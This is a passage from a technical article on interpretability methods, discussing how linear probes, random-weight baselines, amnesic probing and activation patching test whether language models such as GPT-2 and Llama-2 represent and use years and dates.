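An average of word vectors can't distinguish John Adams the president from John Adams the composer. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each person with a Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The vectors for people explained 80% of the variance in death years, compared with 65% for averages of Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors. On the same people, Llama-2-7B reached 82%, a difference from the person vectors that was within the margin of error, and Pythia-2.8B reached 74%.

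This is an impressive result for vectors that involve no processing of context, but the comparison with Llama-2 is uneven. Each vector is already matched to the right person, while Llama-2 has to infer which John Adams a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is a source of the datasets and usually gives a person's death year near the start of the article, so a person's vector may encode the year itself from nearby text. Only 63% of the figures have such a vector, and those figures are easier to date with every method. Llama-2 still had the smaller median error, 84 years compared with 109. Barenholtz accordingly presents the result as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the right person is known.

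He also tested whether the probe on Llama-2 relies on information already present in the static word vectors. He subtracted from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from those vectors. This removed at most a third of the activations' variance, but R² for death years fell from 0.78 to around 0.3. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions had almost no effect. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore also in the name's static vector. The test can't establish whether that information amounts to a timeline, because the subtraction would largely remove either a timeline or a set of century labels.

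### Why word associations follow the calendar

It may seem odd that counting which words occur together should produce anything like a timeline. Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Static embeddings approximately encode, for each pair of words $i$ and $j$, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. In Wikipedia, this association between two years depends mainly on how far apart they are. For example, 1732 occurs more with 1735 than with 1835, and 1532 occurs more with 1535 than with 1635. Karkada and colleagues found that the association fades roughly exponentially with distance.

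They prove that the principal components of the embeddings must then be waves along the timeline, with the slowest waves first. A linear probe recovers the year by adding waves together until they approximate a straight line. For something that wraps around, like the months, the first $N$ pairs of waves explain a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^2}$$

of the variance, which is 61% for one pair and 89% for five. Years don't wrap around. In their solution for this case, the first wave covers between half a cycle and a full cycle, so it explains between 61% and 98.6% by itself, depending on how quickly the association fades. A few principal components are therefore enough to date a year from ordinary word embeddings, and Gurnee and Tegmark's result with few components doesn't require anything more sophisticated.

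The explanation probably extends to names. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the data on which months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the embeddings. "December" occurs near "ski" and "August" near "beach", and enough such words depend on the season to restore the order. Similarly, a medieval king's name should occur near words for medieval things, even in texts that never give a date. Their experiment was on months, though, so the extension to names is an inference.

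The theory also gives a reason to expect numerical order in GPT-2's token embeddings for the start years. An attention head can't create that order by itself. If head 7.10 attends only to the 32, its output is a linear function of the rescaled residual stream at that position, so a linear probe there could also find anything that a linear probe finds in the head's output. Comparing the head with the token embedding, as suggested earlier, therefore tests what the layers before the head contributed.

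In that comparison, both probes should use only a few principal components. In the experiments by Karkada and colleagues, the error on unseen years peaked when the number of components equaled the number of training years. A probe that uses all 64 of a head's entries could be near that peak, because the split described earlier has 77 or 78 training years.

### Models with random weights

Another way to find out what the layers contribute is to randomize their weights and fit the probe again. Researchers either randomize the whole model or keep the trained token embeddings and randomize only the layers. A fully randomized model has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from token to token, so a probe for death years could learn that names containing "Louis" tend to belong to certain centuries. If the trained embeddings are kept, the probe can also use whatever they contain about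 time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper treats random networks as a statistical test. It fits the probe to the trained model and to $B$ random versions of it, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to BERT on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and identifying parts of speech. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

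The paper's third experiment used the places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset to compare the trained layers of Pythia-160M, a very small model, with random layers on top of the same trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude, and the random layers gave about 0.38. Without this comparison, a probe on the mostly random network would look quite successful. The trained layers did better, and by the last ones the difference was far too large to be chance. The experiment did not include death years, but the scores for Llama-2's token embeddings, 0.31 and 0.52, suggest that random layers would preserve a good deal of information about them too.

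Random layers preserve so much because random projections tend to keep similar vectors similar. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives this explanation for a related result. It searched the activations of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters for readable features. With random weights, the search still reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 with the trained weights.

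*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models identify who did what to whom in a sentence, and it uses a stricter baseline. This baseline leaves the layers random but trains the token embeddings on the task. Only a score above it counts as evidence that the ability emerged in the model's original training. A version for death years would train the embeddings to predict dates, which would show how accurately the best possible hints from individual tokens could predict them.

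### Dating people and texts from unseen periods

Even if static vectors and language models score similarly on familiar periods, they might differ on unfamiliar ones. Barenholtz sorted the historical figures by death year, cut the list into five roughly equal blocks, and held out each block in turn. The table gives the median errors in years, with scores from a random split for comparison.

| Held-out deaths | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
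|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| Median error, random split | 174 | 139 | 101 |
| R², all held-out blocks | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| R², random split | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The large errors are in the first and last blocks, where the probe has to extrapolate. In the three middle blocks, which have training data on both sides, Llama-2's errors are close to those on the random split. This is consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark, who found almost no loss when they held out whole centuries, because nearly all their held-out centuries also had training data on both sides.

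GloVe also does about as well on the middle blocks as on the random split. This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's argument from held-out centuries. Passing their test is evidence that a model doesn't use a separate, unordered marker for each century, but averaged word vectors also seem to pass it. People who died around 1500 share some vocabulary with those who died around 1400 and some with those who died around 1600, so a probe on word associations can interpolate between those two groups.

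The pooled R² is better evidence for the language models. Llama-2 and Pythia stay above zero, while GloVe, Word2Vec (−0.16) and Wikipedia2Vec's vectors for people (−0.27) do worse than always guessing the average. The vectors for people match Llama-2 on familiar periods, so this difference suggests that the order in Llama-2's activations extends a little further. Llama-2's R² is only 0.19, however, which is still a poor timeline. Failure to extrapolate doesn't prove that a model has no timeline, because the years may lie along a curve, and a straight line fitted to one part of a curve will miss the rest.

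Dated texts show the same pattern. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. They built a time axis without training a probe, by adding up the vector differences between a few pairs of early and late texts. They then ranked the other texts by how closely their vectors pointed along this axis.

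With three pairs of State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, the rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the true order for one model from Voyage AI and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. This measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the models ordered about 90% and 80% of pairs correctly. The researchers also ranked each party's speeches separately, so that the axis couldn't simply separate Republicans from Democrats, and those correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

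They then averaged the vectors of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. As a control, they picked days at random and labelled them early or late regardless of their dates. Labelling the same days correctly gave much higher correlations than these arbitrary labels, so the order doesn't come from noise in the vectors. An axis worked best when its example days were close to the period being ranked. It could order days between the examples, but it failed on days before or after them.

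Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects gradual changes in what the news is about rather than an abstract sense of time. For example, an axis from "lockdown" to "vaccine" would order the days of the pandemic well but be useless for ordering articles from 2025. When they masked years, events and people's names, some of the order remained, though they call this result preliminary. A probe on averaged static vectors of the same articles would show how much of the order comes from vocabulary alone.

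### Names that point to the wrong period

Barenholtz says his comparisons can't fully determine whether language models outperform static word vectors through a more refined use of word associations or through something of a different kind. He doesn't claim that language models lack a model of time. His largest model was Llama-2-7B, and a larger one might extrapolate better. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, so the baseline may underestimate how much year information word associations provide.

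He suggests testing cases in which the true date conflicts with the date the words suggest. The composer Virgil Thomson, for example, shared his first name with a Roman poet but died in 1989. If a probe on Llama-2 dated many such people correctly while a probe on averaged word vectors placed them too early, the hints in their names couldn't explain Llama-2's success. Associations with the person could still explain it, because Thomson's own vector in Wikipedia2Vec would presumably also point to the twentieth century. To rule those out, researchers could invent people, state their dates in the prompt, and check whether the probe follows the stated dates.

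Whether the model uses the date is a separate question, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on individual neurons.

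## Why a decodable year may play no part in the answer

Suppose a head in GPT-2 writes just two numbers at the last position of the prompt. The first is the start year. The second is a marker, which is 1 if the start year is 50 or later and 0 otherwise. For a war that began in 1732 the head writes (32, 0), and for one that began in 1760 it writes (60, 1). The later layers turn these numbers into a score for the end year 45:

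$$\text{score} = 2 + 0 \times \text{year} - 4 \times \text{marker}$$

The score is 2 for 1732 and −2 for 1760, so the model favours 45 only in the first case, as it should.

A linear probe with weights 1 and 0 reads the start year from this head without error, even for years that were not in its training data. But if we change the first number from 32 to 60 and leave the marker at 0, the score is still 2, because the later layers multiply the year by zero.

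The later layers respond only to the marker, which by itself explains about 75% of the variance in start years. The extra precision that the probe finds has no effect on the answer. This is easy to miss because the model's behaviour does depend on the start year. Changing the prompt from 1732 to 1760 lowers the score because it changes the marker as well as the more precise year information.

Weights in a real model are rarely exactly zero. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that read from 768 entries, so a change in almost any direction will affect some of them a little, and "unused" is usually a matter of degree. But before any later component reads the residual stream, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. If a head added the start year equally to all 768 entries, a probe on the head's output would decode it, but the subtraction would remove it before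 it reached the rest of the model.

The residual stream at the 32, after the last layer, is another exception. A probe there would very probably still recover the start year, but no later attention head can move it to the final position, so it can't affect the end year. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same pattern in image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the prediction.

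### How unused years get there

Attention heads can copy information that later layers don't use. When a head attends to the 32, it multiplies the whole residual-stream vector at that position by one fixed matrix. Suppose the later layers use only the fact that the token is a number. If the matrix also preserves the directions that encode the number's size, the head copies the size too. Training adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors, so it does little to remove extra information that doesn't cause errors.

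The year may also correlate with something the model does use, like the marker in the example. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes this problem for grammar, where a probe may rely on each word's identity and predict its grammatical category as a by-product. A probe for death years could similarly succeed because the model uses the difference between kings and film directors.

Finally, the activations may carry the year because it is useful for other prompts or for later tokens. The same head runs on every text, so it may copy the exact year here only because other texts require it. Later positions can also read the activations at the current one, so a year that plays no part in predicting the next token could still help predict a later one.

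### Training data in which the property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created such a situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For their experiment on tense, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the model choose among the three answers. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects.

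For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally large random samples of the full data, in which these properties did vary. They then fitted probes to both sets of models using ordinary sentences. The test words didn't occur in the probes' training data, so memorizing words couldn't help.

The table gives probe accuracies for two of their models. One adds up a sentence's word vectors. The other averages the outputs of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. Guessing would give 50%.

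| Property | Word sum, property varied | Word sum, property constant | BiLSTM, property varied | BiLSTM, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.4 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 76.6 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 75.5 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Probes were almost equally accurate whether or not the property could help the model in training. Much of the information came from the static GloVe vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the BiLSTM from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4% with the full training data. On the smaller datasets, these probes were still about as accurate when tense varied (63.8%) as when it was constant (63.1%).

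They also built an artificial task in which the model had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings, chosen at random. The c was noise, but probes detected it well above chance. When they made the model's vectors smaller, the probes detected the c less accurately, while the model did its task just as well. Large vectors seem to have room for information that the task doesn't need, and GPT-2's vectors are larger than any in this experiment.

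The evidence has some weaknesses. The models were small, and none was a transformer. The automatic method for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. Probes on networks with random weights might also reach accuracies just above 60%. But that would strengthen the case against inferring from a probe's accuracy that a model uses the information, since a random network has learned no task.

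### Removing what the probe finds

If the model uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the classifier reads. For a single direction $w$, the new activation is $h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$.
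3. Train another classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until the classifier does no better than always giving the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the reduced activations and measure how its predictions change.

Repeating the removal makes it more thorough but less specific. In the two-number example, the first round removes the year and leaves every score unchanged. The marker still indicates roughly when the war began, so the second round removes it too. The score for 1760 then rises from −2 to 2, which makes it look as though the exact year mattered.

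Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions. As a second check, they gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained its output layer and tested whether its accuracy recovered. They used six grammatical properties and measured how often BERT's final layer predicted the right word, which was 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
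|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes easily detected where phrases start and end, yet BERT did slightly better after this information was removed. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was less than 0.1 in absolute value, with a p-value of 0.871. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't measure how important a property is for the model's task.

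The correlation is weaker evidence than the result for phrase boundaries. With only six properties, it would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy also overstates how well some of the probes do. The probe for named entities scored 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. If we measure each probe by how many points it gains over that baseline, the rank correlation between probe success and the loss in word accuracy is 0.77.

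Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2%, respectively, about 0.6 and 1.1 points below random removal. Removing the year could likewise affect answers to one kind of prompt but not another.

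Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six experiments. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. In their reruns, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. They then tried two methods that remove at most one direction per label. With mean projection, which uses the differences between the average activations for each label, removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while random removal barely changed it. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop to 7.1% suggested. They didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries, the clearest case of information that BERT didn't use.

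### Larger models

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They analyzed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a fixed set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

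Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. But the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading about five times as much as the shared features did.

These numbers exaggerate the difference, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Their probe ranking also ignored whether a feature was active on these prompts, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Once they took activity into account, removing the 16 features most important to the probe changed 17.6% of the answers. The experiment is therefore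 mainly a warning against judging importance by a probe's weights. The entries of a GPT-2 head that get the largest weights in a year probe may not be the ones that matter to the later layers.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the two-number example. It looked only at trials on which a language model gave the wrong value. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". This slightly overstates the result, because the information may have raised the correct value's probability, but not enough to make it the model's answer.

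Two other studies compared probes with interventions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined medical errors by two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of shifting the model's activations. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on all 4,096 entries of the activation vector in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, succeeded at every layer. Interventions had by far their clearest effect at layer 5, so the probe's success did not indicate where to intervene.

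None of this means that decodable years usually go unused. In OLMo2-7B, the year direction that van Adrichem and colleagues found controls verb tense, while directions they chose at random do not.

### A readout of the year in five languages

The difference between decodable and used information matters for *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tries to explain why models handle dates better in some languages than in others. The paper tests two possible explanations, that tokenizers break dates into unhelpful pieces and that some models lack an orderly internal timeline. Its 15,000 questions cover date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. It scores each tokenizer by how badly it fragments dates, and each model's timeline by the R² of a linear readout of years, months and days.

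Across models, the correlation between a straighter timeline and higher accuracy was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. Fragmentation's correlation with accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. A regression on 285,000 individual answers showed the same split between languages. The paper concludes that tokenization limits performance in Arabic and Hausa, and that the timeline limits it in the other three.

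The readout of the year is weak evidence for this conclusion. An ordinary regression could fit the 35 years perfectly, even with the year labels shuffled, because the activations have far more entries (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models). Counting each of the three date formats as a separate example would give only 105. The paper describes no penalty on large weights, no held-out years and no control task. The scores differ between models, so something must have kept the fits from being perfect, but it is unclear what.

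The large number of answers also gives a false sense of precision. Each pair of model and language has one timeline score, so 19 models and five languages provide at most 95 different values. The study covers 20 models, but OpenAI doesn't release the activations of two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Timelines can therefore be measured for only 18 models, one fewer than the regression includes.

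A better readout would still not show whether the model uses the timeline. Models with more or better English training data may have both a straighter timeline and better date arithmetic, without using the timeline to do the arithmetic. The analysis is, in the paper's own words, "correlational and probe-centric". Testing whether the timeline matters would require moving a year's representation along it and checking whether the model's answers shift too.

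### When the probe fails

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a model makes no use of the year, because the probe can fail even when the information is there. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, "the information cannot be used by the model". Ravichander and colleagues say more cautiously that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. There is some logic to this, because a model can't use information that isn't there.

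Suppose a head writes the start year as a positive number for half of the nouns and as a negative number for the other half. For a war from 1732 it writes 32, and for a dynasty from 1732 it writes −32. If the two groups have the same start years, the head's output has no correlation with the year, and the best linear probe has an R² of zero. Two neurons in the next MLP can recover the year exactly:

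$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$$

GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function, but they could do nearly the same. The later layers could then depend entirely on the year, even though a linear probe on the head failed to decode it.

Elazar and colleagues' own results suggest that something like this happens in BERT. They removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers until a linear classifier could no longer find it, but probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had probably rebuilt the information from a form that the linear classifiers couldn't read. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only linearly encoded information.

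A probe may also fail because it was given the wrong target. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange weekdays and months in circles and use these circles to add days and months. A single regression would do badly on these circles, and on years if they lay on a full circle, but two regressions, one for each coordinate, would do well.

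Researchers still disagree about what the circle means. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) presents evidence that only the seven weekday points are meaningful to the model, not the spaces between them. This may be specific to weekdays, since there are only seven.

Numbers raise the same issue. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that a probe based on waves recovered integers from their embeddings more accurately than an ordinary regression. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended this to the layers of six language models. On a wave that repeats every ten years, 32, 42 and 52 fall on the same point. The wave therefore encodes the last digit of a year but almost no information about whether the year is early or late, so the usual regression would fail on a head that carried only this wave.

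An earlier paper, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), found no clear advantage for nonlinear probes. This may be compatible with the wave probe results, since that paper measured how far predictions were from the true number, while the wave probes had to identify the number exactly. A linear probe can get close to the true number without being precise enough to identify it.

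In the middle layers of the image models that count objects, patching the positions that showed objects changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those positions. They may have carried an intermediate result instead of the count. Similarly, several heads in GPT-2 could each supply part of the start year, and a probe on any one of them might fail to recover the year.

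A failed year probe is more informative if the researcher first runs it at the "32" token, where the year is certainly present. If it fails there too, the problem is the probe or its target, and its failure at the last position is not evidence about the head.

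## Interventions that test whether the model uses the year

To find out whether GPT-2 uses the start year in a head's output, a researcher has to change that output and check whether the predicted end years change accordingly. The change can range from deleting the whole output to shifting it along one direction. A narrower change is less likely to alter other information, but it can more easily miss information that the model uses.

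### Four ways to change a head's output

The crudest intervention is to ablate the head by replacing its output at the last position with zeros or, better, with its average output over many prompts. The average contains nothing about a particular start year, but it keeps whatever the head adds to every prompt, such as a general tendency to predict numbers. Zeros remove that too, so the model may get worse for reasons unrelated to the year.

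A narrower intervention removes only the direction that the probe reads, as amnesic probing does in each of its rounds. The rest of the head's output is unchanged.

In patching, the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a prompt with a different start year. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction $d$ to the output $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The probe's weights are not always a good choice for $d$. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, $y + n$ and $n$, where $y$ is the start year and $n$ depends on the noun. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Steering along these weights would also lower the second number, even though changing the start year changes only the first. A safer choice is the head's average output for late start years minus its average output for early ones, since the differences between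 nouns cancel out.

| Intervention | Prediction if the model uses the year | Random comparison | What no change may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | The cutoff blurs or no longer follows the start year | Ablate other heads with outputs of similar size | The model doesn't need this head, perhaps because others carry the year |
| Remove the probe's direction | The same, but probably weaker | Remove random directions along which the output varies as much | The later layers ignore this direction, or they can read the year from another |
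| Patch in another year's output | The cutoff moves towards the other year | Add a random vector as long as the difference between the two outputs | The head doesn't set the cutoff by itself |
| Steer along a direction | The cutoff moves earlier or later, depending on the sign and size of the step | Add random vectors of the same length | The direction is wrong or the step too small |

Patching and steering test more specific predictions than the other two interventions. Almost any damage to a model can make its cutoff less sharp, but damage is unlikely to move the cutoff cleanly from 32 to 60.

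### Tracing the start year through GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues used patching to find the parts of GPT-2 small that produce its end years. For each prompt, they made a copy whose start year ended in 01, such as 1701 instead of 1732. If a component normally raises the probability of years after 32, patching in its activation from the 1701 prompt should raise the probability of years after 01 instead. The years 02 to 32 are wrong answers for 1732, so the probability difference should fall.

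With ordinary patching, replacing the output of MLP 10 also changes the input to layer 11, so we can't tell whether MLP 10 affected the prediction directly or through layer 11. Hanna and colleagues therefore used path patching, which replaces an output only along a chosen route. To measure the direct contribution of MLP 10, for example, they put its 1701 output into the final sum from which GPT-2 makes its prediction, but kept its original output in the input to layer 11.

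They did this for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time. The largest direct contributions came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. Since an MLP can't read from earlier positions, they then traced back where these MLPs got the start year. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

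An appendix supports the view that head 7.11 in the caption is a mistake for 7.10. It lists 7.11 as one of two heads outside the original circuit that GPT-2 uses to continue a number sequence. The other is 6.1, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* adds to its list of heads for the year-span task.

Hanna and colleagues then tested the seven heads and four MLPs together. They gave the true start year only to this circuit and ran everything else on the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. They report this as 89.5% of the original performance, although the rounded figures give 89.0%. The cutoff was slightly sharper, at 8% instead of 6%.

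In the reverse test, the circuit received the 01 prompts and the rest of the model received the true start year. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. If all the probability went to two-digit years, invalid years would get 68.3% and valid ones 31.7%. This result is more informative than a drop to zero, because we would expect it if the circuit were raising the probability of years soon after 01.

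The replacement prompts had the same noun and century as the originals. The 89.5% therefore means that GPT-2's other components need to contribute little information about the start year, not that GPT-2 could do the task without them.

Head 7.10 also pays different amounts of attention to different start years, and rather little to 01, so a patch from 1701 changes how strongly the head copies from that position as well as what it copies. Hanna and colleagues separated the two effects in an appendix. Replacing the vectors that determine the attention weights lowered the circuit's performance by 15%, while replacing the value vectors at the start year, which the heads copy, disrupted it entirely. This is the study's most direct evidence that GPT-2 uses the year in these heads' outputs, though it applies to the heads as a group.

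### From the start year to later years

The heads don't seem to do the comparison themselves. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the matrix GPT-2 uses to turn its final residual stream into token scores, a method called the logit lens. For a prompt with 1732, the heads' outputs favoured the token 32, which is an invalid answer.

MLPs 9 and 10 instead favoured all the years after the start year, and MLP 11 favoured roughly the next 50. MLP 8 acted mainly through later MLPs. Patching its direct contribution to the prediction lowered performance by 14%, while patching its contribution through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. MLP 10 acted mainly through its direct contribution, which lowered performance by 56% when patched, compared with 16% for its indirect contribution.

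Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied MLP 10 more closely by training a transcoder, a wider network that reproduces an MLP's output with only a few features active at a time. They calculated how much earlier components contributed to each feature on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". The important features received information about two-digit numbers through head 9.1, which agrees with the circuit Hanna and colleagues had found.

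These transcoder features responded to start years in certain ranges and raised the model's scores for the years that follow. A handful of them recovered most of GPT-2's performance, although the transcoder never quite matched the original MLP. If MLP 10 works this way, it needs to detect ranges of years, and a single number line may not be enough for that. The direction found by a year regression could then be only part of what the later layers read.

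GPT-2 also uses the year in the wrong way on some prompts. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it should predict a number below 32, but it predicts a larger one. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit here and for years BC, where the second number should also be smaller. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses the year even when its answers are wrong.

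### The ordered directions GPT-2 could do without

Hanna and colleagues also looked at the form in which the heads pass on the year. They reduced several kinds of activations to their two main principal components and plotted one point for each of the 97 start years. The points were ordered by year for the outputs of head 7.10 and the input to MLP 8, but not for the outputs of head 7.8.

But the static year embeddings were already largely in order, so the heads may just have moved this order to the last position. When Hanna and colleagues ablated the directions they had found with principal components, GPT-2's performance hardly changed. They conclude that the model "does not rely on them alone", and the result doesn't support a stronger claim.

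A small example shows why we can't conclude that GPT-2 doesn't use the order. Suppose two heads, A and B, both write the start year at the last position, and the later layers set the cutoff at the larger of the two numbers they write, $a$ and $b$. An MLP can calculate this easily, because the maximum is $b + \max(0, a - b)$.

| Change for a prompt with 1732 | A | B | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 32 |
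| Remove A | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Remove B | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A with 1701 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Patch A with 1760 | 60 | 32 | 60 |

The cutoff depends entirely on the year from these heads, yet removing either head alone has no effect. If we tested each head separately and added up the results, we would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The patch from 1701 also does not reveal head A's role, while the patch from 1760 does, because the later layers use the larger number. If they used the smaller number, the patch from 1701 would work instead, so it is worth patching towards both earlier and later years.

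Two directions within a single head can duplicate each other in the same way. The two main principal components contain most of the variation in the outputs, but the winding curve that Modell and colleagues found suggests that the year may also be present in smaller ones. A more conclusive test would remove the ordered directions from all seven heads at once, then check whether a new probe could still recover the year.

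### Why removing one direction is not a test of necessity

*Refit the Probe* applied this check to models trained on three simple tasks: determining whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), tracking a series of permutations, and counting open brackets. The main experiments used five types of small network, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. Training each type on each task with four random seeds produced 60 models.

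The experiment fitted a linear probe for the correct answer in one layer of each model, removed the probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For one set of transformers on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. With the direction removed, those transformers lost almost a third of their own accuracy on the task, even though the information was still there.

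The paper explains this with an activation that contains the same quantity twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. The removal will make a model fail if it uses the first number but won't affect a model that uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$, because the intervention didn't remove $y$ from the activation.

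*Refit the Probe* therefore repeatedly fitted a probe and removed the directions it used, and compared the effect with that of removing random directions, as in amnesic probing. It stopped when a new probe did no better than chance or when 100 of the layer's 128 directions had been removed. The losses below are fractions of the model's accuracy above chance.

| Transformer's task | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Chance | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
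|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Permutations | 96 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets | 100 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Brackets, first 32 directions only | 32 | – | 0.091 | 0.829 | 0.038 |

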